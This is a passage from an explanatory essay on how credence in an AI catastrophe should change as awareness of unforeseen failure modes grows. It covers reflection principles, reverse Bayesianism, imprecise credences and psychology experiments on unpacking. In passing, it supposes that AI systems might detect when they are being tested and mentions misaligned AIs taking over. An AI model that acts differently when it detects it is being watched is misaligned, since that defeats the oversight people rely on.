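0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × y = 0.10

So y must be 0.07. A year without a discovery has to reassure them as much as a discovery would worry them.

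It is hard to see how they would get down to 0.07. Suppose that after a quiet year they decided nothing was missing and cut the catch-all to 0. If the probabilities of the older named failure modes and of no AI catastrophe stayed in the ratio 7:90, C would still be 7/97, or about 0.072. To reach 0.07, they would also have to become slightly less worried about failure modes they already knew, and not finding new ones is a strange reason to worry less about those.

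The problem arises because a catch-all of 0.03 is too small for the discovery they expect. After that discovery, the credence in "a way missing from the January list" would be 0.020 + 0.042 = 0.062. Half of that is 0.031, which exceeds today's 0.03 even if the case without a discovery adds nothing.

The person is more likely to think that a quiet year would leave the catch-all's probability at, say, 0.02. In that case, its probability today should be 0.5 × 0.062 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.041. With the ratio of 7:90 unchanged, C is now about 0.11. It would rise to 0.13 after a discovery and fall to about 0.09 without one. So a person who expects discoveries to reveal further ignorance should give the catch-all a higher probability before the first one.

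### Planning over many periods

Karni and Vierø consider a single discovery. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends the model to many periods. In each period, the person may discover several things or nothing. The number of possible histories grows faster than in an ordinary model. With two available actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary model that also began with 4 would have 16 after two periods and 64 after three.

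People in this model can plan for discoveries, but only under descriptions such as "something unknown turns up". Their plans are consistent looking forward, because they do not expect to change how they rank the options they can already describe. But a discovery can make the plans inconsistent looking backward. Suppose a factory owner makes plastic for water bottles and plans several years of investment, and someone then discovers that the plastic contains a toxic component. The owner may drop the plan and still think it was right given what they were aware of when they made it.

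Vierø also assumes that people do not expect to find, on average, that they have overvalued or undervalued unknown consequences. This resembles reflection, but it concerns the value of those consequences rather than their probability. The rule for probabilities is closer to reflection. After a discovery, a person's beliefs about whatever they could already describe match their earlier beliefs conditional on "something unknown turns up". If they could already describe C, their possible later credences in it will average out to their present one.

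The model gets this result by making the content of the discovery irrelevant to those older beliefs. Suppose the person's credence in C, given that one new failure mode turns up, is 0.13. They must then move to 0.13 whether the new failure mode is far-fetched or easy to bring about. Real people would want to distinguish the two, and they can do so and still obey reflection as long as the credences they might reach after different discoveries average 0.13. Vierø accepts that forward consistency may sometimes be too strong, for example if greater awareness makes people more averse to uncertainty they cannot quantify.

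Another axiom, which Vierø calls perhaps the most controversial, keeps a person's attitude to the unknown fixed, so that after a bad discovery they expect the remaining unknown consequences to be no worse and no better than before. Vierø defends this by arguing that they know nothing about how good or bad those consequences are, and that one bad discovery does not mean fewer like it remain. The axiom still lets people change how likely they think further discoveries are. But the axiom is hard to accept for failure modes, because someone who finds a very severe one that everyone had overlooked has some reason to think that the others still missing may also be severe.

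### Years without a discovery

The models of Karni and Vierø describe how consistent people would behave, and neither contains data on whether real people worry less when they discover nothing. Schipper's paper came from a joint project with Stephan Jagau to test experimentally how people predict novelties.

Under the rules for unseen species, seeing nothing new is informative. After the 20 accidents, the chance that the 21st would be of a new kind was 0.286 by the rule of Pitman and Zabell. For the 22nd, the chance falls to 0.273 if the 21st is of a familiar kind and rises to 0.295 if it is of a new one.

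There is reason to doubt that people usually reason this way about C. A new failure mode arrives on a particular day, often in a paper or a conversation, and prompts them to reconsider. Nothing comparable happens on a day when nobody thinks of anything. Someone who reviews their credence only after discoveries will have many occasions to raise it and few to lower it. (Psychologists' experiments on neglected catch-alls suggest that many people would not have set aside the 0.03 in the first place.)

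How much a year without new failure modes should lower the person's credence in catastrophe depends on how hard people searched for them. Suppose the person spent the year looking. They think the chance of finding none was 0.5 if AI is going to cause catastrophe in a way they have not conceived, and 0.8 otherwise. The overall chance of finding none was then 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.791. After finding none, their credence in the catch-all falls from 0.03 to 0.015/0.791, or about 0.019, and their credence in C falls to about 0.090. If they had not looked at all, they would have been almost certain to find nothing in either case, and neither credence should change.

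To guard against only ever raising their credence, a person can review it on fixed dates, such as every January, and note how much they and others have searched since the last review.

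## Conscious unawareness without a definite expectation

A person may know that their list of failure modes is incomplete and still have no idea how probable the missing ones are. They cannot say whether a year of new ideas would take their credence in C to 0.12 or to 0.30. Because they have no expected later credence to compare with today's 0.10, they cannot apply the reflection principle.

### When the average does not exist

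Steele and Stefánsson allow for this in Awareness Reflection, which requires today's credence to equal the expected later credence only if that expectation is "well-defined". For it to be well-defined, a person needs a complete set of the credence functions they might have later, with a positive probability for each. They must also be certain that only their awareness will change, because the reports describe only changes of that kind. If they see a 10% chance that a drug or an overwhelming experience will also affect their judgment, the reports' probabilities add up to 0.9, and the averaging formula leaves out the other 0.1.

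The conditional form of the principle needs less, since it concerns one report at a time. But a person's credence in C given a report may not exist either, because they give the report a probability of 0 or have no credence in it at all. For such cases, Steele and Stefánsson offer a weaker version. It requires only that the credence given the report not be greater than the number in the report, whereas the original requires the two to be equal. A credence that doesn't exist isn't greater than anything, so someone who has never considered how probable C is, given that they will later report 0.20, doesn't violate the weaker version. Someone whose credence in C given that report is 0.30 does violate it. A credence of 0.10, the kind that leads to an expected rise, satisfies the weaker version but is still open to the betting argument, because the bookmaker can reverse the bets whenever both numbers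 exist.

Partial opinions about future credences can still constrain today's credence. Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that their credence in C will be 0.12 next year and a 20% chance that it will be 0.08, but has no opinion about what it will be in the remaining 30% of cases. If their credence in C given each of these two reports matches the number in the report, the reports contribute 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.076 to today's credence. The other cases contribute between 0 and 0.30. Today's credence must therefore be between 0.076 and 0.376, so it could be 0.10 but not 0.05.

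Reflection doesn't apply when a person's opinions are too incomplete to yield an average for their future credence. Someone who says "I have no idea what the gaps in my list would do to my credence" is in this position. They have no expected rise in credence, so their case is not an exception to the principle.

Declining to give exact figures is not enough to reach that position. Suppose the person says that their credence will certainly not fall below 0.10 next year and that it has at least an even chance of reaching 0.12. They have no exact average, but every exact set of probabilities consistent with these claims gives an average of at least 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.11, so a current credence of 0.10 is too low. By contrast, someone who thinks only that a rise is more likely than a fall, with no view about the size of either, has a likely rise but no expected rise, and reflection allows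 a likely rise.

### Several probabilities instead of one

Imprecise credence, which represents a person's opinion with a set of probability functions, lies between having a definite expectation and having none. In the earlier example, the three rules for unseen species gave C credences of 0.074, 0.098 and 0.100. A person with no reason to prefer one rule could keep all three.

Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, reads such a set as a record of what the person is prepared to judge, which is only what holds on every function in the set. This person thinks C is less probable than a coin landing heads, because all three numbers are below 0.5, but has no view on whether the probability of C is above 0.08. On the same reading, a person expects their credence in C to rise only if the average later credence is higher than the present one according to every function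 in the set. If it is higher according to some functions and lower according to others, there is no fact about which way the person expects their credence to move.

Unawareness itself may produce sets of this kind. In *Ambiguity and awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) describe an urn whose contents depend on two numbers, i and j. If i is 3, the next ball added is black when j is 0 and white when j is 1. Someone who knows about both numbers can use a single probability function over all their combinations, which gives one distribution for i if j is 0 and another if j is 1. Someone who has never heard of j cannot formulate that function. They may find both distributions for i reasonable, along with any mixture of the two, without being able to say what separates them.

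The same could happen with C. Let J be the proposition that AI systems can tell when people are testing them, and suppose that C has a probability of 0.30 if J is true and 0.05 if it is false. Someone who has never thought of J may look at reassuring test results and find that 0.05 and 0.30 both seem like fair readings of them. Then J occurs to them, and they give it a credence of 0.2. Their credence in C becomes:

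0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

In the model of Grant and colleagues, each newly discovered proposition splits every possibility in two and merges the probability functions in pairs, leaving the person with twice as many possibilities and half as many functions. When new evidence arrives, the person instead updates each function separately. A fully aware person has a single function left, so a range from 0.05 to 0.30 would have narrowed to one number.

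This explains how evidence can seem to support several numbers at once, but the 0.05 and the 0.30 come from an observer who knows about J. It is less clear how someone without the concept would arrive at them. The range for C also narrows only if the person has a precise credence in J once they think of it. A real person might find J as hard to put a number on as C, and their range for C would then stay wide.

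### What DiGiovanni's argument implies for C

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends a much more radical imprecision. The essay is about choosing between actions, and it summarises a longer series addressed to effective altruists, people who try to use their time and money to do the most good. DiGiovanni holds that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, one must have reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences across the universe, would rate the first higher.

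According to DiGiovanni, people's grasp of the consequences is too coarse to provide such grounds. A hypothesis such as "misaligned AIs take over" covers futures that differ greatly in value. People can divide it into narrower hypotheses, but even the narrowest they can manage are too broad to show whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms. There is also a catch-all for consequences that nobody has thought of, and very little constrains what one should believe about it. The possibilities people have thought of are not a fair sample of the rest, since people may, for instance, be more likely to think of those that interest them. DiGiovanni concludes that the value of any action is a wide range rather than a number, and that for any two actions, some reasonable ways of filling in the details favour the first and others the second.

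Only part of this carries over to a credence in C. A person can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe without judging how bad its various forms would be, so wide differences in value within a hypothesis don't directly make the estimate harder. The estimate also doesn't require comparing two actions when their effects might favor either one. A person whose range for C runs from 0.08 to 0.27 can still be sure that C is less likely than not.

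The problem with the catch-all carries over to the coarse proposition. "AI causes catastrophe in a way I have not conceived" is the sort of proposition DiGiovanni has in mind, and its probability depends on failure modes that may be unlike the familiar ones. If people notice dramatic scenarios more readily than dull ones, their lists may omit many dull ones, but nobody can say how many or how probable those are. A person might reasonably allow any probability from 0.01 to 0.20 for the catch-all. Adding 0.07 for the named failure modes gives a range of 0.08 to 0.27 for "AI causes catastrophe".

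Unforeseen safeguards could also lower the 0.07, but that doesn't justify assuming that they balance the unforeseen failure modes. DiGiovanni rejects the equivalent assumption about actions. Not knowing whether the missing considerations would raise or lower the probability is no evidence that they cancel out, and discovering one should change what we believe about the rest.

Some of the objections that DiGiovanni answers are stronger for C than for the value of actions. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness is no deeper a problem for precise expected values than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing, whereas impartial values apply to outcomes far more detailed than anyone can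 describe. That reply has little force against a credence in C, because C is itself a coarse proposition. It is still fair to complain that any exact number would be arbitrary, since even the rules for unseen species assign different probabilities to the catch-all.

Another objection is that everyday decisions also involve unforeseen possibilities, yet nobody concludes that people have no reason to prefer one option to another. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. Imprecision matters when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to complete a coarse picture. The verdict does depend on such choices when the goal is the good of the whole universe, because people understand the mechanisms poorly and have often discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. C falls somewhere between everyday decisions and that case. It concerns one planet, and people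 who study AI know something about how it fails, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to test a credence against.

### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, questions the diagnosis itself. West wrote the essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an August 2026 event for replies to DiGiovanni. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. Then another person points out that a campaign against beef might therefore increase the total time animals spend on factory farms. The listener has learned no new fact. West concludes that the listener had lacked the time to work out what their beliefs implied, and that unawareness is usually of this kind.

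West treats a person's successive estimates as a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one. This is the reflection principle applied to thinking instead of evidence. Let v be the estimated difference in value between two actions, and let M be the expected squared distance between v and the estimate the person would reach after unlimited thought. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that further thought would reverse their ranking:

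chance of a reversal ≤ M / (M + v²)

The same inequality applies to a credence. If a person's credence is 0.10, the chance that further thought will raise it to 0.20 or higher is at most M / (M + 0.10²). If they expect it to move by about 0.05 in either direction, M is 0.0025 and the limit is 0.0025/0.0125, or 1 in 5. Without an estimate of M, reflection gives only the limit of 1 in 2.

West suggests estimating M from how much one's estimates have moved so far. An unexpectedly large change increases M, and a long run of small ones reduces it. West also claims that people tend to think first of the considerations they would find most important, so later ones matter less and less. The leading chess program, Stockfish, similarly searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing and stops when the choice has settled. Pedro Afonso objected in the comments that chess programs can rely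 on judgments tuned on many similar games, while the future may be unlike anything people have seen. West answered that the inequality holds regardless, but agreed that the estimate of M warrants some scepticism.

This account fits failure modes that someone could have thought of given more time, as with the person who had never connected the software behind electricity grids with AI. It is a poor fit for scenarios that depend on an undiscovered fact, because no amount of thought would lead someone to them. Scenarios that depend on a concept nobody yet has may be almost as hard to reach by thinking.

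The account also does less to restore a definite expectation than it may seem. West assumes that people cannot foresee the direction of their own changes of mind, supports this with a brief betting argument, and derives the average only from this assumption. A person who can't say how far their credence might move has no value for M either. West accepts that the limit may not be small, for instance if a person discovers something every day that wildly changes their estimates. Still, someone who has kept a record of their past estimates of C can use it to construct an expectation, and it would be odd for them to ignore the record.

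### A range that is certain to widen

Imprecise credences can change in a way that looks like a plain violation of reflection. The philosopher Roger White used a coin case to argue against them on these grounds, and Molinari examines a variant. Jack has a coin that you know is fair, and he knows whether some proposition X is true. You have no idea about X, so the functions in your set range over every credence in X from 0 to 1. Jack paints over both sides of the coin, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and you see which label comes up.

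Before the toss, every function gives heads 0.5. If "X" comes up, the coin has landed heads exactly if X is true, so your credence in heads becomes whatever your credence in X was. If "not X" comes up, it has landed heads exactly if X is false. Here are four functions from the set:

| Credence in X | Heads, before | Heads, if "X" comes up | Heads, if "not X" comes up | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
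| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every function assigns each label a probability of 0.5, so the average later credence in heads is always 0.5 and each function satisfies reflection. But whichever label comes up, the set's range for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to everything from 0 to 1, which philosophers call dilation. You can be certain in advance that the top of your range for heads will rise to 1, even though the expected change in credence is zero under every function.

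White objects that if you know which attitude you will rationally have after the toss, you should have it already. Molinari accepts a common answer, that a range of numbers is not a whole attitude. The functions with a high credence in heads are those with a high credence in X if "X" comes up, and those with a low credence in X if "not X" comes up. The two later states have the same range for heads but are different states of opinion, and you don't know which you will be in.

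Something similar can happen to C. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that companies will introduce powerful AI slowly or quickly. They believe that one of the two carries a 0.18 chance of catastrophe and the other 0.02, but they have no opinion at all about which is more dangerous. Whatever credence a function gives to "slow is more dangerous", its credence in C is now 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10. Once the person learns whether companies are introducing AI slowly or quickly, their credence in C spreads out to the range from 0.02 to 0.18, whichever it is.

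So a person at 0.10 can consistently be certain that the highest probability of catastrophe they regard as reasonable will rise, but not that the lowest will. Suppose the function that gives C its lowest credence today gives it 0.05. If that function satisfies reflection, its expected later value for C is also 0.05. The bottom of the later range can't be higher than this function's later value, so the function's own expectation for the bottom is at most 0.05. Anyone who is certain that both ends will rise therefore violates reflection for at least one function in their set.

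That reasoning assumes that the person updates each function separately, as people do with evidence. In Grant and colleagues' model, functions merge when awareness grows, and the bottom of the range rose from 0.05 to 0.10 while the top fell from 0.30. A new failure mode could narrow the range by explaining why two numbers both seemed reasonable, or widen it by raising a question on which the person has no opinion.

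### Reflection for sets of probabilities

A principle for imprecise credences has to permit what happens in the coin case without permitting everything. Molinari discusses two such principles. One of them, Identity Reflection, says that one's present set of credence functions should be S, on the supposition that one's whole later set will be S. Molinari proves that it holds for anyone who is certain to conditionalize every function in their set on the true member of a partition. But it is hard to apply because people rarely have opinions about their entire future state of mind.

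Pointwise Reflection, which the philosopher Sarah Moss proposed, applies to one proposition at a time. On the supposition that V will be the set of a person's later credences in a proposition A, all their present credences in A should lie within V. In the coin case, V is the range from 0 to 1, which includes 0.5.

The principle fails if the set has gaps. If you gave X only the credences 0.4 and 0.6, those would also be your only credences in heads after the toss, so 0.5 would not be among them. Molinari therefore applies the principle only to convex sets, which contain every mixture of any two of their members. Molinari also extends it from propositions to quantities, because two sets can give the same range to every proposition and still give different expected values for a quantity such as the number of deaths.

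Molinari's proofs from conditionalization require a partition of possible evidence, which a person does not have when some failure modes are unforeseen. A second argument is more promising here. Its premise is that one defers to a state of opinion if one thinks it would lead to better decisions. A person might think this of their more aware self without knowing what that self will have thought of.

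If Pointwise Reflection holds for each possible V, averaging over them gives a weaker norm that involves no suppositions and requires only that today's credence lie within the range of possible later ones. This is van Fraassen's requirement from the weather forecaster story. Halpern shows that it depends on memory. Someone who has just seen a coin land heads, and knows they will have forgotten the result in a year, is certain of heads now but will give it credence 0.5 then. Similarly, someone who expects to forget some of the failure modes they know could rightly have a higher credence in C today than any they will have next year.

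People who will not forget can apply the norm using only the lowest and highest credences they might come to have. They don't need to assign probabilities to their possible later credences. Suppose a person's credence is 0.10, and they think a year of new ideas will leave it somewhere between 0.04 and 0.30, but cannot say how likely any value in that range is. The norm allows them to stay at 0.10. If they instead think their credence will be at least 0.12 whatever happens, the norm requires them to raise it to at least 0.12 today, even if they have no idea whether it will end up at 0.12 or 0.60.

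The norm is weaker than full reflection. If the possible later credences are 0.10 and 0.20, it permits a current credence of 0.10, even though giving 0.20 any positive probability would raise the expected later credence above 0.10. For someone who can't rule out any later credence, the span runs from 0 to 1, so the norm permits any current credence.

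## Whether the later, more aware credence deserves trust

Under the reflection principle, a person's credence today should match the one they expect to have later, which makes sense only if the later credence is worth deferring to. If someone expects their credence in C to rise from 0.10 to 0.20, the rise could come from understanding something they had missed or from reading a frightening story. The limits on how likely a large rise can be, which Carlsmith applied to AI, also hold only for people who trust their later credences.

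### Later opinions that are no guide

Briggs sorts the counterexamples to reflection into six kinds. One involves a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly. Another is ordinary forgetting, such as when someone sees a coin land but will not remember the result in a year.

Frank Arntzenius described a third kind, which does not require forgetting. Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. You are now travelling through the mountains, so you are certain of your route. Once you arrive, you will remember it correctly, but you would have the same memories after a sea voyage, so your credence that you came through the mountains will drop to 0.5.

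The other three are closer to the puzzle about C, because the person changes their mind after hearing or learning something:

- A magician called Persi probably knows how a coin landed, and is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you.
- A scientist at a small-town university believes they have made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason.
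- An agnostic is considering a PhD at a university where all the professors think people can choose what to believe, and expects to become a believer in God there.

Briggs's Qualified Reflection applies only to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. It does not apply to people who take the drug, because the drug may make them overrate their evidence or falsely believe that God has told them they can fly.

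Qualified Reflection applies to the scientist, so Briggs holds that they should become less confident at once. If the scientist expects the evidence against the discovery to be sound, they have no reason to wait for it, even if expecting evidence is different from having it. A person who says "I will raise my credence in C once I have seen the new failure modes" makes the same mistake of waiting, provided that what they will see justifies the rise.

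Qualified Reflection does not fit unforeseen failure modes well, because nobody can plan to conditionalize on an idea they have not had. Steele and Stefánsson's condition is that only awareness changes. They consider this to be in line with Briggs, whom they read as requiring people to be certain that they will still be the same agent.

### A discount for expected mistakes

Few people are certain that they will reason well in future. For everyone else, Briggs offers a formula called Distorted Reflection:

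P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is how far the person expects r to exceed the credence they would reach by conditionalizing on true evidence. D is negative if they expect r to be too low. In the magician example, you are 90% sure that Persi knows how the coin landed, and you will become certain of heads if he says "heads". But he has a 90% chance of knowing and a 5% chance of guessing correctly, so the right credence would be 0.95 and D is 0.05.

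Now suppose that a person thinks they are equally likely to stay at 0.10 on C or to move to 0.20. They trust the 0.10. If they reach 0.20, they think there is an even chance that they will have good reasons for it. Otherwise a vivid story will have carried them away, and 0.10 would still have been right. D for the later credence of 0.20 is then 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and their credence in C given that report is 0.15. Today's credence should be:

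0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125

If they trusted the later 0.20 completely, their credence today should be 0.15, but they could stay at 0.10 if they gave that later figure no weight.

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus alone, so it cannot show that a particular D is reasonable. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier ones. With Persi, the easier quantities are available because you can list what he might say, but nobody can list failure modes they have not thought of. So someone who wants to keep a credence of 0.10 could simply declare that D is 0.10, but they need an independent reason for that figure.

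To discount a later rise in C, a person has to think that their mistakes will mostly be in the direction of more worry. Knowing that they sometimes make mistakes is not enough. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe Rational Joe, who knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence but thinks he is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. His expected errors cancel out, so he follows the reflection principle.

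### Insight or interference

Steele and Stefánsson exclude epistemic interferences from their principle, but they also hold that almost any change of credence can be reasonable when awareness grows. If there are no general rules for how credences should change, nobody can tell a sound change from an unsound one by comparing the numbers before and after. For example, someone's credence in "AI causes catastrophe" could rise from 0.10 to 0.20 because they noticed that most electricity grids depend on a few software suppliers, or because they just watched a disturbing film.

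One proposed test is to look at how the person reached the new credence and whether anything interfered with their deliberation. A drug would clearly count as interference, but most of the experiences that change people's minds about AI are harder to classify, and someone who doesn't want to raise their credence could call any of them an interference.

In the example of the agnostic, how far the student should defer to their later self depends on how we understand the PhD. Briggs considers three possibilities. The university may ruin the student's judgment, in which case reflection does not apply. It may teach them to recognise a kind of evidence they used to miss, in which case they should defer to their later self. Or it may do some of each, in which case they should defer only in part.

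Someone with a credence of 0.10 in C might similarly consider a job at an organisation where everyone is worried about AI, and expect to be at 0.30 after a year. The new colleagues know about failure modes that the person has never heard of. But it may also be uncomfortable to be the only calm person in the office. If the person thinks that reading the same material alone at home would take them to 0.20, then 0.10 of the expected rise probably comes from the company and not the arguments. (Discussing the arguments with experts could also improve the person's understanding, so this comparison may discount too much.)

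### A new idea that changes the prior

An unsound change can also happen without any outside influence. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes people who are not fully confident in their prior, the credences they start from. They assign weights to several priors and adopt the one with the greatest weight. Schipper takes this procedure from Pietro Ortoleva, in whose model people may abandon a prior after an event that it made very improbable. In Schipper's version, a new idea alone can lead them to abandon it.

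Schipper's own example has a person switch from a credence of 1/2 to one of 2/3. To apply it to C, suppose that someone gives a weight of 0.9 to a view on which C has a probability of 0.10, and a weight of 0.1 to a view on which it has a probability of 0.20. They adopt the first view. Then they think of G. The first view leaves open how likely G is, so it splits into ten versions, each with a weight of 0.09. The second view has only one version, which keeps its full weight of 0.10 and is now the most probable:

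| | Before G | After G |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the top version with C at 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Weight of the top version with C at 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Credence in C that the person adopts** | **0.10** | **0.20** |
| Credence in C averaged over all versions | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The person's doubt about their first view can be as small as one likes, as long as that view splits into enough versions. Each version gives C the same probability as the view it came from, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But the person's credence in C has doubled, so to an outside observer they seem to break the rule.

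Under Steele and Stefánsson's conditions, this does not look like interference, because the person has taken no drug, received no evidence, and used the same procedure as before. Under Awareness Reflection, someone who foresaw the switch should therefore defer to the later credence of 0.20. That would be a mistake, because the versions with C at 0.10 still have a combined weight of 0.9, and nothing about G favours the other view. The credence doubled only because one view split into more pieces than the other. A person who averaged over the views would have stayed at 0.11.

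Schipper intends the model for transformative ideas, a notion from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Such ideas may undermine the grounds for a person's old prior and so justify a switch. If the first view assumed that safe systems stay safe in combination, and G is a plausible scenario in which they do not, then the first view deserves less weight. The average would then rise as well, and the later credence would be worth deferring to. But Schipper's rule does not allow this, because it keeps the total weight of each view constant. It is therefore not enough for the later self to be "just as rational" if the person's way of choosing a prior was faulty from the start.

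### Experiments on longer lists

Psychologists have studied how seeing more of the parts changes people's judgments of a whole. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group saw the diagram with three branches missing. They should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they put only some of them there.

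People who were not mechanics did worse. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of cases under "all other problems" and a combined 39% under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the effect: people do not think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and they trust the diagram to be complete. They identified the first as a broad cause. If people treat C in the same way, a catch-all of 0.03 may well be too low. The car experiment cannot show how much too low, because the researchers removed branches they knew were important, whereas nobody knows how important the missing AI failure modes are.

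Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Replacing a coarse description with an explicit list of the ways it could be true, which is called unpacking, should then raise the judged probability. In one study they asked students about the causes of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Some questions were about broad categories, and others were about parts of these, such as heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, or accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

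| | Judged as one category | Sum of the judgments of its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Dividing the category raised the total in both rows, which brought the students' estimates closer to the truth for natural causes but took them further from it for unnatural causes. The parts add up to 126%, so some of these judgments must have been too high.

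*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, illustrates the effect of unpacking with a criminal trial. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky asked one group for the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. They asked another for the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and this group's median answer was higher. Support theory offers two explanations. The longer description may have reminded people of hung juries, which they had overlooked, in which case the first group's answer was too low. Or it may have given more prominence to a possibility they had already considered, in which case the second group's answer may have been too high.

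A longer list does not always raise the judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the listed examples were typical. Typical examples had no effect, and atypical ones lowered the judgments. People thought a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than a death from "a disease", although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people think about the listed examples instead of the more typical ones that would otherwise come to mind. Someone who reads a list of obscure failure modes might similarly stop thinking about the pathogens and wars that had worried them most.

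The variety of the examples also affects people's judgments. In the first of four experiments, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 86 Italians to judge the probability of 12 events, such as a randomly chosen person going on holiday in a European country. One group read similar examples ("Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country"), and another read varied ones ("Portugal, Ireland, Austria, or some other European country"). Across the 12 events, the average judgment was highest with varied examples, lower with no examples, and lowest with similar ones. This suggests that considering three kinds of cyberattack would raise a person's credence in C less than considering a cyberattack, a pathogen and an accidental war, even if the items were equally probable.

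The six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) likewise found that describing an event in more detail could make it seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. The longer description was harder to take in, and people took this difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

Experience does not seem to protect people from these effects. One experiment involved 32 men who had planned searches for missing people. Those who first considered five ways a missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability to the person being outside it than did those who first considered possibilities inside it.

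None of these experiments concerned AI, and most compared different groups instead of following the same people as they learned of new possibilities. They still give someone whose credence is 0.10 reason to doubt that learning of each new failure mode must raise it. They also show that a rise in credence may reflect how the risk is described as much as the risk itself.

### Beliefs after a surprise

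Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, followed the same people before and after a surprise. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, and estimated the probability of each prize. The researchers then added 15 balls from a second urn, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others, and asked for new estimates.

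The new balls did not change the ratio of 80s to 190s, so the participants had no reason to change the ratio of their estimates. On average they hardly changed it, which fits reverse Bayesianism. But of the 343 people whose answers the researchers could compare, only 68 kept the ratio constant, while 153 raised it and 122 lowered it, mostly by small amounts.

The result for the catch-all is more relevant to C. The estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so participants could leave room for prizes they had not seen. In about half the sessions, the researchers warned that they might add new kinds of balls at any time. On average, participants left no room for unseen prizes before the surprise, with or without the warning. After the surprise, those who had been warned began to leave some.

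In a second experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn, and the researchers asked them directly about "any other possible outcome". About a third still expected a new colour after 30 draws. People may need a prompt before they give a catch-all any probability, although the two experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the different results.

The comparison with AI is limited because the surprise in the first experiment changed what was in the urn, whereas an AI failure mode can be possible before anyone thinks of it. In the sessions without a warning, participants had also been told that the urn contained exactly two prizes, so they were right to assume there were no others. The participants who ignored the warning are harder to excuse.

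### Which number to correct

Suppose a person's credence is 0.10, and they expect it to be 0.20 once they know more failure modes. There are two main explanations. Today's credence may neglect the catch-all, as in the car experiment, in which case they should raise it now. Or vividness may inflate the later credence, in which case they should discount it when the time comes.

*Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) supports the second diagnosis. It found that people overestimate how often some causes of death occur and underestimate others, and it traced these errors to how often people hear about a cause and how easily they can remember or imagine it. Participants could not avoid these influences even when told to. So someone who plans to discount a frightening scenario should probably decide on the size of the discount beforehand, instead of trusting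 themselves to stay calm.

Carlsmith tends to side with the later self, who will have seen more, but makes an exception for someone with a phobia of flying. That person knows they will think a crash much more likely once on the plane, but should not raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith adds that the same standard must apply in both directions. Someone who would dismiss a future rise in worry as panic, but welcome a future fall as good sense, is not really assessing their later judgment.

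A person can look for evidence about which diagnosis fits them by asking how likely AI is to cause catastrophe in a way they have not thought of, without trying to imagine one. If this question alone raises their credence in C from 0.10 to 0.13, the old figure probably left something out, since no vivid scenario inflated the new one. But the question draws attention to catastrophe, so they should also ask about safeguards nobody has thought of yet.

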